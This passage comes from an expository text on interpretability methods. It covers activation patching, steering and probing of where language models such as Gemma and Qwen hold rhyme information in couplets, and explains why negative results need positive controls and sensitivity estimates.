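Patching one layer at a time shows at what depth the information moves. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word works in the early layers and stops working around layer 30. Patching the line break starts to work at about the same depth and peaks at layer 33, where 0.63 of the lines took the other rhyme (95 percent interval 0.48 to 0.78). After layer 30, the model apparently reads the rhyme from the line break rather than from the word. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word works throughout, and patching the line break has almost no effect at any layer.

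The 0.63 also comes from the best of 62 layers, but patching all layers together, which requires no choice of layer, gave a similar 0.67. The small number of prompts is a bigger weakness. The interval comes from resampling only five pairs, whose rates ranged from 0.40 to 0.90, and intervals based on so few pairs tend to be too narrow. Ma and Rui also steered the models by adding the average difference between two rhyme families, using ten families and 20 held-out prompts for each comparison. Steering at the line break changed the rhyme in 85 to 95 percent of Gemma-3-27B's lines when applied between layers 30 and 40, but had no clear effect in the other two large models.

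Ma and Rui traced the transfer in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, the units within a layer that separately read from other positions. At the line break, three of these heads, in layers 28 and 30, direct at least 95 percent of their attention to the last word. When the changed word could affect the line break only through the five heads, 57 percent of lines took the other rhyme, compared with none when random sets of heads were used instead.

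For the models where probes succeed and patching fails, Ma and Rui suggest that attention copies information about the last word to the line break, but later computation never uses it there. A probe would still find it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how a model can rhyme without using the line break. In the larger models it examines, the model begins the second line with little planning and retrieves the rhyme sound near the end.

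Copying can't be the whole explanation in every model. *What's the plan?* (2026) examines a feature in Gemma 2 9B, which is a direction in the activations that another network learned to identify. The feature is active on words ending in "-ight" and on the line break after the first line of an "-ight" couplet. It is inactive on the line break after the second line, even though that line also ends in an "-ight" word. If attention always copied the previous word's sound to the line break, the feature should be active at both line breaks.

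Steering at the line break also changes the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B, but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Patching the line break had no effect in Gemma-3-12B, which is larger than Gemma 2 9B, so size alone may not determine whether a model uses this position. But the steering and patching results aren't directly comparable, because steering can push an activation further than patching does.

### When a probe finds nothing

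Probes can also fail to find information that is there. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.3-billion-parameter model on sequences from an artificial grammar, then used probes to predict the tokens it would write next. The probes were small neural networks that received the activations from every layer and position of the opening tokens. Accuracy was clearly above chance only for the very next token, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

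They argue that these probes set an upper limit on what a linear probe could find, because a linear probe is a special case. The limit applies to the functions a probe can represent, but not to what it learns from limited data. The longest openings had 24 tokens, each with 24 layers of 1,024 numbers, so a probe had about 590,000 inputs. A linear probe on one well-chosen cell has far fewer inputs and could do better on new sequences.

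Success on the next token doesn't show that the probes could detect anything further ahead, because the last activation in the opening directly determines the model's probabilities for that token. A better check would be to run the probes on a model known to encode later tokens. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues may have had such a model among those they trained to find paths through a network of nodes. They compared compressed summaries of these models' activations before and during the answer. For short paths, the activations before the answer shared more information with the second intermediate step than with the first. But they report probe results only for the grammar.

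A positive control tests a method on a case where the answer should be positive. If the method fails there, a negative result elsewhere is weak evidence. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Sion gave Gemma-4-31B a description of a network with two branches and asked it to choose the better branch. Sion wanted to know whether the activation just before the answer contained the path along the branch that the model was about to reject.

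The first probe had to identify a state on the rejected branch in both of two related networks. It succeeded in 2 percent of 293 pairs, about as often as guessing would. A classifier given only seven features of the text and the model's choice succeeded in 19.5 percent. Sion then found that the probe couldn't even identify states printed in the prompt right next to the chosen action, so its failure wasn't evidence about the rejected branch.

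Sion built a new probe and, as a positive control, required it to identify the first state on the chosen branch from 12 candidates with at least 80 percent accuracy. The probe's score on this control depended heavily on the amount of training data.

| Training networks | Accuracy on the positive control |
|---|---|
| About 218 | 0.394 |
| About 421 | 0.621 |
| About 852 | 0.752 |

Even the lowest score is well above the chance level of 0.083, so the probe was detecting something, but not reliably. At this stage, Sion classed a near-chance result of 0.479 for the rejected branch as inconclusive. With more data, the control reached 0.886 on new networks, and the rejected branch scored 0.521, where chance is 0.5 (p = 0.18). The first result could have come from a weak probe, but the second is evidence that there was little for the probe to detect.

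More training texts would make the signal in the imaginary study easier to detect. Suppose each of the 4,096 activation numbers has independent noise with a variance of 1, and the class means are 2 apart. The best direction then has an AUROC of 0.92. A difference of means fitted to 200 texts averages only about 0.62, because noise in the two estimated means tilts the direction away from the best one. With 2,000 texts, it averages 0.79. Chance alone can produce 0.61 on 100 test texts, so a researcher with 200 training texts would miss this signal about half the time.

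Researchers can measure a method's sensitivity by adding a signal of known size to the data and counting how often the method detects it. In simulations, Braun's test detected about 80 percent of planted effects that were half the size needed for it to detect all of them. Braun recommends reporting the smallest detectable effect with any negative result.

A positive control may also be easier than the real task. Sion's probably was, because the first state on the chosen branch appears directly in the prompt, while finding where the rejected branch leads means combining several rules. Sion notes that passing the control doesn't guarantee the probe could detect every form the information might take.

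The control also has to pass at the token position being probed. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, tested whether various directions lie within a subspace for moral content. At the last token before the reply in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, known moral directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47. The 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557, so the measure couldn't distinguish moral directions from random ones there. A low score for another direction at that token would not show that the direction is unrelated to moral content.

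In the couplet study, patching the last word serves as a positive control. It changed the rhyme in 76 percent of Qwen3-32B's lines, so the method works in that model, and the 1 percent rate at the line break is evidence about where the model holds the rhyme. In Qwen3-0.6B, patching the last word changed the rhyme in only 1 percent of lines, so we can't infer much from the low rate at the line break.

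In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) used poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. Jacopin patched the activations at the line break, at all layers, from one poem into another and had Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the patch (p = 0.12). Jacopin estimates that the test could have detected a rate of 1.4 percent. The model opened the line with the other poem's third-line ending 33 times, compared with 4 without the patch, so the patch influenced the next word but had no detectable effect on the rhyme.
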